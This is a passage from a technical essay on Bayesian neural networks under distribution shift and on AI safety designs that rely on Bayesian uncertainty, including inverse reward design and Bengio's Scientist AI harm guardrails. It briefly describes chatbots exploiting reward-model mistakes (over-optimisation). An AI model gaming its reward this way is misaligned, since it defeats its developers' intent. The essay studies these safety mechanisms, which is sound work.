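The last integral equals 1 for every prior. Prior standard deviations of 1 and 0.001 therefore get the same score, although the first makes the network fragile and the second makes it robust. Held-out data don't distinguish them either if the input is constant there too.

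This helps explain a reassuring result from the 2021 HMC runs. On the film reviews, Izmailov and colleagues got 86.6% accuracy with a Gaussian prior, 86.3% with a mixture of two Gaussians and 86.9% with a heavier-tailed logistic prior. They also varied the variance of the Gaussian prior on both the reviews and CIFAR-10, and every value they tried beat ordinary training. They concluded that a network's architecture matters more than the prior on its weights. That may be right for familiar inputs, but priors that differ only along constant directions can't be told apart by testing on such inputs.

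The habit of reading a training penalty as a prior probably contributed to the mistake. The penalty pulls every undetermined weight to zero, but a draw from the corresponding prior would almost never have all those weights at zero. In *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?*, a response to Wenzel and colleagues, Yao (2020) warns that engineers developed today's architectures and regularisation methods for point estimates, and often tuned them for that purpose, so there is little reason to assume that they also suit a full posterior. His example is the lasso, a penalty that often works well for point estimates. The corresponding Bayesian prior does worse than the horseshoe prior, which puts more probability both close to zero and far away from it.

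Yao also simulated linear regressions with 100 observations and 20 inputs, using the correct form of model. A variational approximation predicted new data better on average than accurate samples from the posterior, even though it was much too narrow. This would contradict the proof only if the true coefficients came from the prior, and the post doesn't say that they did. A reader raised this point in the comments about a related example with a flat prior, from which coefficients can't be drawn. In a postscript, Gelman adds that he sometimes finds the posterior's peak more sensible than the whole posterior. He has no good general answer to when this happens, but constant directions are at least one such case.

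### When ignoring the new input is dangerous

MAP's default can also be badly wrong. Suppose a hospital trains a logistic model to predict serious bleeding after surgery, and none of its patients takes a certain drug. The input for the drug is zero throughout training, so MAP gives it a weight of zero. If another hospital uses the model on patients who do take the drug, the predictions will leave out any effect the drug has on bleeding.

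For a patient whose other inputs give a score of −3, MAP predicts a risk of 5% whether or not the patient takes the drug. If the drug's weight has a prior standard deviation of 3, the BMA predicts 19% when this patient takes the drug. The table gives the patient's expected log loss in that case (lower is better).

| True effect of the drug | True risk | MAP | BMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.19 | 0.28 |
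| Adds 4 to the score | 73% | 2.24 | 1.26 |

The BMA's loss is 0.09 higher than the other method's if the drug is harmless and 0.98 lower if it is dangerous. Both methods predict "no bleeding" in either case, so they have the same accuracy. But a doctor might look more closely at a patient whose predicted risk is 19%, and would have no reason to if it were 5%.

Which default is better depends on where the new variation comes from. Sensor noise rarely helps predict the label, but a new drug or a rare symptom often does. No calculation on the training data can distinguish these cases, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

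### Is low confidence a failure?

One can defend the BMA by arguing that a Bayesian model should be unsure about images unlike its training data. On this view, people should use the model's low confidence to set such images aside, rather than expect it to label them correctly.

Izmailov and colleagues anticipate this reply. They note that near-exact averaging improves accuracy as well as uncertainty on familiar images, so it's reasonable to expect both. Deep ensembles are also better than MAP at detecting strange inputs and classifying shifted ones, so the two goals don't have to conflict. Many of the corrupted images remain easy to recognise, and they argue that a model that represents uncertainty well shouldn't make highly uncertain predictions when an image is only slightly unusual.

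Caution can explain why the Bayesian model average (BMA) gives its top label a lower probability, but not why that label is so often wrong. If the model's assumptions held, the BMA's top label would still be the best available guess. But on strongly pixelated images, the top label from the maximum a posteriori (MAP) solution was right far more often.

The log-likelihood results also count against the defence, though less consistently. A network that assigned 10% to each of the ten classes would get −2.30 on every image, however badly corrupted, so the penalty for too much caution is limited. Even so, the small CIFAR-10 network's BMA scored worse than MAP under the strongest pixelation and impulse noise, although it scored better on average.

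The argument that people can still recognise the images is less decisive. People recognise a pixelated horse partly because they have seen many pixelated and blurred pictures, whereas the network was trained only on clean photographs, which don't show that coarse blocks are irrelevant to the label. Given only the training data and the usual prior, uncertainty about such an image may be justified. But the network's engineers know that pixelation doesn't turn a horse into a ship, and the prior doesn't include that knowledge.

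CIFAR-10-C tests models on pictures altered in ways that shouldn't change what they show, so the choice of test inputs carries information about the true relation between image and label. This violates the proof's condition that whoever chooses $x$ knows nothing extra about $w^*$. The choice favours methods that ignore new variation over methods that allow for the possibility that it matters.

The benchmarks are still fair, because real cameras also produce noise and blur that leave the label unchanged. But they test only changes of that kind. A benchmark where the new input, like the drug, sometimes changed the answer might rank the methods differently. Slavutsky and Blei's 2025 proposal, which makes a model less certain when a formerly constant input changes, would score much better there than on noisy digits.

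### The opposite problem, a posterior that narrows too much

Critics had described failures of Bayesian averaging long before 2021, but those failures had a different cause. Izmailov and colleagues cite papers by Pedro Domingos (2000), Thomas Minka (2000) and Andrés Masegosa (2019), in which no setting of the model's parameters describes the world well. The posterior then concentrates on the least bad setting, and the average loses the variety that might have compensated for the poor fit.

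For example, a coin lands heads half the time, but the model allows only two possibilities, a 20% chance of heads or a 70% chance, with equal prior probability. After 50 heads in 100 throws, the odds are about 800,000 to 1 in favour of 70%, because it is the closer of the two. The BMA therefore predicts heads with probability 0.70. A fixed mixture with 60% of the weight on the second possibility and 40% on the first would predict exactly 0.50. The expected log loss is 0.78 for the BMA and 0.69 for the mixture, and more throws only move the BMA's weight further towards 70%, which is wrong. Minka's title describes the difference: *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*. Averaging over a posterior accounts for uncertainty about which single setting is right, and enough data removes that uncertainty even when no setting is right.

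| | Coin | Constant directions |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model contain a good setting? | No | Yes |
| What happens to the posterior? | It contracts onto a poor setting | It stays as wide as the prior |
| Do more data of the same kind help? | No, they make it worse | No, they change nothing |

Izmailov and colleagues argue that their networks must have a good setting of the weights, because the MAP solution is one and it stays accurate under the shift. This argument is convincing for noisy digits but less so for corruptions on which MAP also does badly. On digits corrupted with a stripe, for example, MAP and the Bayesian network each got only about a third right.

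The two problems need different remedies. For wrong models, Peter Grünwald and others developed methods that slow the posterior's contraction by giving the likelihood less influence, which corresponds roughly to a temperature above 1. Such methods would leave undetermined weights at least as random as before. Cold posteriors do shrink those weights, but they would make the coin's posterior contract even faster. According to Wenzel and colleagues, Masegosa derived alternatives to the posterior that favour disagreement among the predictions being averaged, and proved that they can do better than the ordinary posterior when the model is wrong. More disagreement would help with the coin, but the HMC samples already disagree too much on a noisy digit.

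A real network's posterior may be too narrow for the weights that the data determine, because no setting of them is quite right, and also too wide for the rest. A single temperature for all weights can't correct both errors, which may partly explain why cooling gave such uneven results on corrupted images.

### Doubting the posterior or changing the prior

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues asked what use better approximations to the posterior would be if the true posterior predicted badly. They considered whether the inference, the likelihood or the prior was at fault. Their diagnostics suggested that the sampler was accurate. Yao was not convinced, because the sampler skipped the accept-or-reject step and the team hadn't reported whether several chains reached the same distribution.

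Their evidence against the prior is more direct. They drew random weights for a 20-layer network from a Gaussian with variance 1 and ran CIFAR-10 images through it. A typical draw assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes. Averaged over 100 draws, the predictions were close to uniform, so the average alone would have hidden the problem. Changing the variance didn't remove the benefit of cooling, and deeper or wider fully connected networks benefited more from it. A commenter on Yao's post objected that the team had used fixed priors with the same scale in every layer instead of the adjustable scales that Radford Neal and David MacKay used in the 1990s.

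Izmailov and colleagues later traced most of the cooling effect on clean images to data augmentation, which weakened the 2020 case against the posterior. But *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) cites another group that built a principled likelihood for augmented images and still found that cooling helped. It also reports that priors based on the data seem to reduce the effect in small models and increase it in larger ones. It adds that theorems about posterior contraction give little guidance for classification, the task in most of these experiments.

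Izmailov and Wilson instead respond to the failure under shift by keeping the Bayesian average and changing the prior, as with EmpCov. This fits the proof well, because according to the proof the fault lies in the assumptions, which is no reason to abandon averaging. But the guarantee holds only if the prior is right about the shift, and an engineer who doesn't know what will change can't confidently write such a prior. MAP and deep ensembles provide a usable default for image noise without anyone having to plan for it.

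Both sides blame the usual prior to some degree. They differ mainly over whether computing the posterior more accurately is worthwhile before someone finds a better prior. For predictions under shift, the evidence so far supports the doubts Wenzel and colleagues raised about the standard posterior, although their experiments used test data that resembled the training data. It also supports Izmailov and Wilson's remedy, at least in the small networks where they tested it.

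### Should exact inference notice unfamiliar inputs at all?

D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that exact inference need not produce high uncertainty away from the data, even when the model is right.

In a simple example, the prior contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ everywhere. Once data from a limited region show that $g$ is correct, no uncertainty about the function remains, even outside that region. Uncertainty remains far from the data only if the prior contains functions that agree on the training inputs and disagree elsewhere.

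To study neural networks without sampling error, they use a known result about very wide ones. With suitable priors, an infinitely wide network becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions for which one can compute the posterior exactly. A kernel $k(x, x')$ gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. After one noiseless observation at $x_1$, the remaining variance at $x$ is

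$$k(x,x) - \frac{k(x,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)}$$

The RBF kernel, a common choice, is $e^{-(x-x')^2/2\ell^2}$. With it, the variance is zero at $x_1$, 0.63 at a distance of $\ell$ and 0.98 at a distance of $2\ell$. Uncertainty returns to its prior level with distance from the data, as people usually expect of a Bayesian model.

ReLU networks have a different kernel. With one input and no bias terms, it is proportional to $x x'$ when the two inputs have the same sign. After an observation at $x_1 = 1$, the variance at $x = 1{,}000$ is proportional to

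$$1000^2 - \frac{(1000 \cdot 1)^2}{1^2} = 0$$

A ReLU network with one input and no biases is a straight line on each side of zero, so one observation at a positive input determines its output at every positive input. Exact inference is therefore completely certain even at an input a thousand times larger than the only one observed. Biases and additional inputs make ordinary networks less extreme, but D'Angelo and Henning found on a two-dimensional problem that the uncertainty of wide ReLU networks followed the data much less closely than that of the RBF kernel. HMC on networks of moderate width gave similar results. In another test, networks with two different weight priors fitted the same one-dimensional data well but gave very different uncertainties elsewhere.

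They also trained an infinitely wide ReLU network to separate pairs of handwritten digits, using 1,000 images per pair. The most uncertain ordinary test digit had much higher uncertainty than the least uncertain picture of clothing. Comparing these extremes shows that the groups overlap, but not by how much. The HMC networks' good detection scores on CIFAR-10 are a reason not to be too pessimistic, but Bayes' rule didn't guarantee them.

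D'Angelo and Henning see a conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and predicting well on them. In their example, the data follow a repeating pattern. A prior that allows only periodic functions had a mean squared error of 0.014 on test data, compared with 0.029 for the RBF kernel. The periodic prior can continue the pattern beyond the training range, and for the same reason its uncertainty barely rises there. The RBF kernel can't continue the pattern, but its uncertainty does rise, which makes the unfamiliar inputs detectable.

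They treat Izmailov and colleagues' priors as chosen to improve prediction. Under shift, the data don't determine how to extend what the network has learned, so the prior has to. Under EmpCov, sampled networks should therefore also disagree less when an input direction that was constant in training changes. This is probably worth it for sensor noise, but at the second hospital the disagreement was the only warning about the drug.

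## What does this mean for AI safety proposals that rely on Bayesian uncertainty?

Some AI safety researchers propose giving a system a probability distribution over what its designers want, or over how the world works, and making it hold back where that distribution is wide. A network weight that keeps its full prior spread is useful here if some part of the system responds to that spread.

### A stated reward as evidence

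Engineers often tell an AI agent what to do through a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. They write it with certain situations in mind, and it can go badly wrong in others. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function has no penalty for it. A robot that follows the function literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest route.

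The team therefore treats Alice's function as evidence about what she wants. The reward of a path $\xi$ is a weighted sum $w^\top\phi(\xi)$, where $\phi$ lists the path's features, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Alice wrote down the weights $\tilde w$, while her true preferences correspond to unknown weights $w^*$. The method assumes that she tends to choose weights that lead to good behaviour, by her true standard, in the training environment:

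$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average of the features over the paths a robot with weights $\tilde w$ would take in that environment, and $\beta$ measures how reliably Alice chooses well. Bayes' rule then gives a posterior over $w^*$.

If the training environment contains no lava, the lava feature is zero on every path, so the lava weight has no effect on this probability. With an independent prior, the weight's posterior equals its prior, as with the black pixel. The team also tested a robot with two sensors that always agreed in training. At test time, one sensor reads lava as the target and the other reads it as grass. The training environment can't be used to determine which sensor the reward should depend on, much as training data can't separate the weights of two pixels that always have equal values.

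### Expected reward ignores the spread

A robot that maximises expected reward can still enter the lava even when it knows that the lava weight is uncertain. The reward is linear in the weights, so averaging it over the posterior gives the same result as using the average weights. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, the robot therefore ignores the uncertainty it has computed.

Suppose path A has a known reward of −10 and also crosses three cells of unfamiliar terrain, which all have the same unknown reward $w$ with prior $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$. Path B has a known reward of −12 and crosses no unfamiliar terrain. The total reward for A is $-10 + 3w$, which has a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 3.

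| Decision rule | Path A | Path B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | −10 | −12 | A |
| Expected reward minus one standard deviation | −13 | −12 | B |

The same kind of free weight worsens the averaged classification of a noisy digit, but here it leads to caution because the second rule uses the weight's spread. This caution also depends on the three cells sharing one weight. If their rewards were independent, the standard deviation would be only 1.7, and the second rule would choose A.

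A MAP solution sets $w$ to zero and has no spread, so it chooses A under either rule. An ensemble of reward models trained in the ordinary way would probably do the same. This is an inference from the image experiments, where ignoring constant directions made ensembles more robust, whereas here it removes the warning.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a different cautious rule. They draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the path whose reward is best in the worst case:

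$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi\, \min_{w \in \{w_i\}} w^\top\phi(\xi)$$

This rule becomes more cautious as the number of draws increases. The lowest of ten draws from $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$ is about −1.5 on average, and the lowest of 1,000 is about −3.2.

Cautious rules also need a reference point. If we count unfamiliar cells relative to path A, then A has 0 and B has −3. The paths still differ in reward by the same amount for every $w$, but now B's reward is the uncertain one, so subtracting one standard deviation favours A. The team got its best results by measuring features relative to their average in the training environment, which makes familiar behaviour the safe default, but they expected the best reference point to vary with the situation.

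In the simulations in "Inverse Reward Design", robots that treated the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted entered lava less often than robots that took the reward literally. This held even when the robot had no lava detector and saw each cell only as a list of 50 numbers.

### When the reward model is a neural network

An undetermined weight doesn't harm the average prediction in a linear model, but it can in a neural network. Suppose a reward model is the two-input ReLU unit from earlier, with $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2$ undetermined. An agent chooses between a familiar option, with $x_2 = 0$, and options where $x_2$ takes new values.

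| Option | Average reward | Average minus one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar, $x_2 = 0$ | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar, $x_2 = 3$ | 1.76 | −0.32 |
| Unfamiliar, $x_2 = 10$ | 4.51 | −1.67 |

An agent that maximises the average would seek out the most unfamiliar option, even though the training data contain no evidence that it is good. An agent that follows the cautious rule would avoid unfamiliar options. If a later layer subtracted this unit's output instead of adding it, the average would make unfamiliar options look worse. This example applies a mechanism found in image classifiers to reward models, and the image experiments didn't test whether real reward models behave this way.

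### The Scientist AI

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to build a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio lists confidently wrong predictions about harm among the things we can't risk from a superintelligent AI.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a design in which a "world model" generates theories of cause and effect in proportion to their posterior probability. A neural network called the "inference machine" then answers questions with probabilities averaged over those theories. The system could serve as a guardrail for another AI by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that probability exceeds a threshold.

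The paper claims that its network converges to the correct prediction "with more and more compute", because the training objective has a single best solution, the Bayesian posterior. The network can practise on unlimited data generated from the world model, so computation determines how close it gets to the posterior. The paper also acknowledges that a question whose premise has zero probability has no defined answer, and that the search for theories may miss good ones. It calls the error that more computation could remove "computational uncertainty", and suggests making the guardrail stricter when this error is large.

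"Correct" here means correct given the prior and the data. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) states that the posterior itself can be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or a model that doesn't fit the world. More computation only brings the predictor closer to that posterior, and the paper's safety argument is relative to the posterior, not to the true state of the world.

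The 2025 paper also says that "more computation means better and more trustworthy answers". The image results give a reason to doubt this for unfamiliar inputs, because HMC used far more computation than the deep ensemble and did worse on corrupted images. But applying these results to the Scientist AI is an inference, because its posterior covers causal theories, whereas HMC sampled a network's weights.

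### What a preference for simple theories does

The 2025 paper's prior favours short theories by halving a theory's prior probability for each extra bit needed to write it down. The paper calls the choice of language for writing theories an important question, and says it remains open whether the Bayesian approach is neutral enough between theories. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio instead describes the training target as the posterior under "a fairly uninformed flat prior".

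These priors could treat an unfamiliar feature very differently. When two theories predict the training data equally well, Bayes' rule doesn't change the ratio of their prior probabilities. Suppose one theory leaves the feature out, and another needs ten extra bits to encode that the feature is dangerous. The second theory then starts out 1,024 times less probable, and data without the feature can't change that ratio. If these are the only two theories, the averaged probability of harm is about 0.1%, and a guardrail with a threshold of 1% allows the action.

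By this reasoning, a model with a simplicity prior should behave more like MAP than like a model with the usual Gaussian prior. It would probably ignore specks on a digit, but it might also ignore the new drug. The 2025 paper counts the same penalty for extra bits as a safety advantage, since ten bits of hidden "agentic instructions" would make a theory 1,024 times less probable.

The Scientist AI would have some protection that the image classifiers lacked, and it would come from broader data rather than more computation. Its designers want to train it on a vast range of written statements. If some of those statements describe lava, the system would have evidence about lava even if no robot in its data had ever encountered any.

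### Acting on the most cautious plausible theory

Averaging can also hide a warning from a minority of theories. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right. If that member is in the minority, a vote may underestimate the danger. They therefore propose acting on the most cautious theory that is still plausible. Suppose there are three theories:

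| Theory | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1% |
| 2 | 35% | 1% |
| 3 | 5% | 90% |

The average probability of harm is 5.5%, so a guardrail with a threshold of 10% allows the action. The cautious guardrail counts a theory as plausible if its posterior probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of that theory and all more probable ones. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the third theory qualifies, and the cautious guardrail blocks the action.

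They prove that if

$$\alpha < \delta\, P(\tau^*)$$

where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true theory always stays in the plausible set. The highest harm estimate in the set is then never below the true probability of harm. The result doesn't require the data to be independent draws from one fixed distribution, but it does depend on the prior. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,024, a 95% guarantee would require $\alpha$ to be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail would have to take very improbable theories seriously. If the true theory had a prior probability of zero, no $\alpha$ would work.

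The team tested this on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that exploded if a payout exceeded a limit. The payouts depended on an unknown string of ten binary digits. All 1,024 strings had equal prior probability, so the prior was correct by construction. The cautious guardrail rejected almost every action when $\alpha$ was close to zero. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a guardrail that used the averaged probability of harm.

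Averaging is less of a problem here than in the path example. Averaging over a free weight usually raises a low probability of harm, as it did for the patient taking the new drug, so a guardrail with a low threshold responds to some of the uncertainty even though it uses only the average. The 2026 design also relies on predicted probabilities. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much.

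### What caution can't make up for

Caution works only as well as the prior over unfamiliar features allows. In the path example, suppose that B has a reward of −14 and the unfamiliar cells are lava, each with a true reward of −100. Subtracting one standard deviation still gives A −13, so the robot chooses A over B and loses 310. The prior gave almost no probability to a reward of −100, and computing the posterior more exactly wouldn't change that. A wider prior would keep the robot out of the lava, but also away from harmless terrain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold, and they expect that it will need to ask its designer questions.

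Caution also depends on which features the model can represent. In one version of the lava experiment, a classifier labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended only on those labels. The classifier had to give lava one of the three labels, and sometimes labelled it "target". The method did worse in this version than when the reward used the raw observations. If lava is labelled as dirt, the robot has no unfamiliar cell to be cautious about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method can't be expected to work well unless the prior includes a reasonable approximation to the true reward. A follow-up, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), assumes only that a prior exists and that one can approximate the posterior, which leaves open where a good prior would come from.

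### Evidence from learned reward models

Chatbot developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to score well on it. With too much of this training, the chatbot exploits the reward model's mistakes, which is called over-optimisation. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites 2024 work in which Bayesian reward models reduced over-optimisation, including on unfamiliar inputs. That work used a Laplace approximation over low-rank adapters, which should keep the prior spread on undetermined weights. The result fits the idea that this spread can help when a system acts on it, but it doesn't show that undetermined weights caused the improvement.

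Other researchers estimate the uncertainty differently. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses ensembles or prompts a language model to estimate it. The paper also cites earlier methods that maximise a lower confidence bound, the kind of rule that led to path B. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) infers a posterior over the reward functions that a language model may be pursuing, to find where its goals are ambiguous.

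To test directly whether the concern raised by the image results applies to reward models, researchers could compare near-exact sampling of a reward model's weights with an ensemble, using kinds of answers that neither saw in training. They would score the average reward and a cautious version of it separately, because weights that the training data don't constrain could make one worse and the other better. It is unclear whether anyone has run this test on a reward model or a safety monitor.
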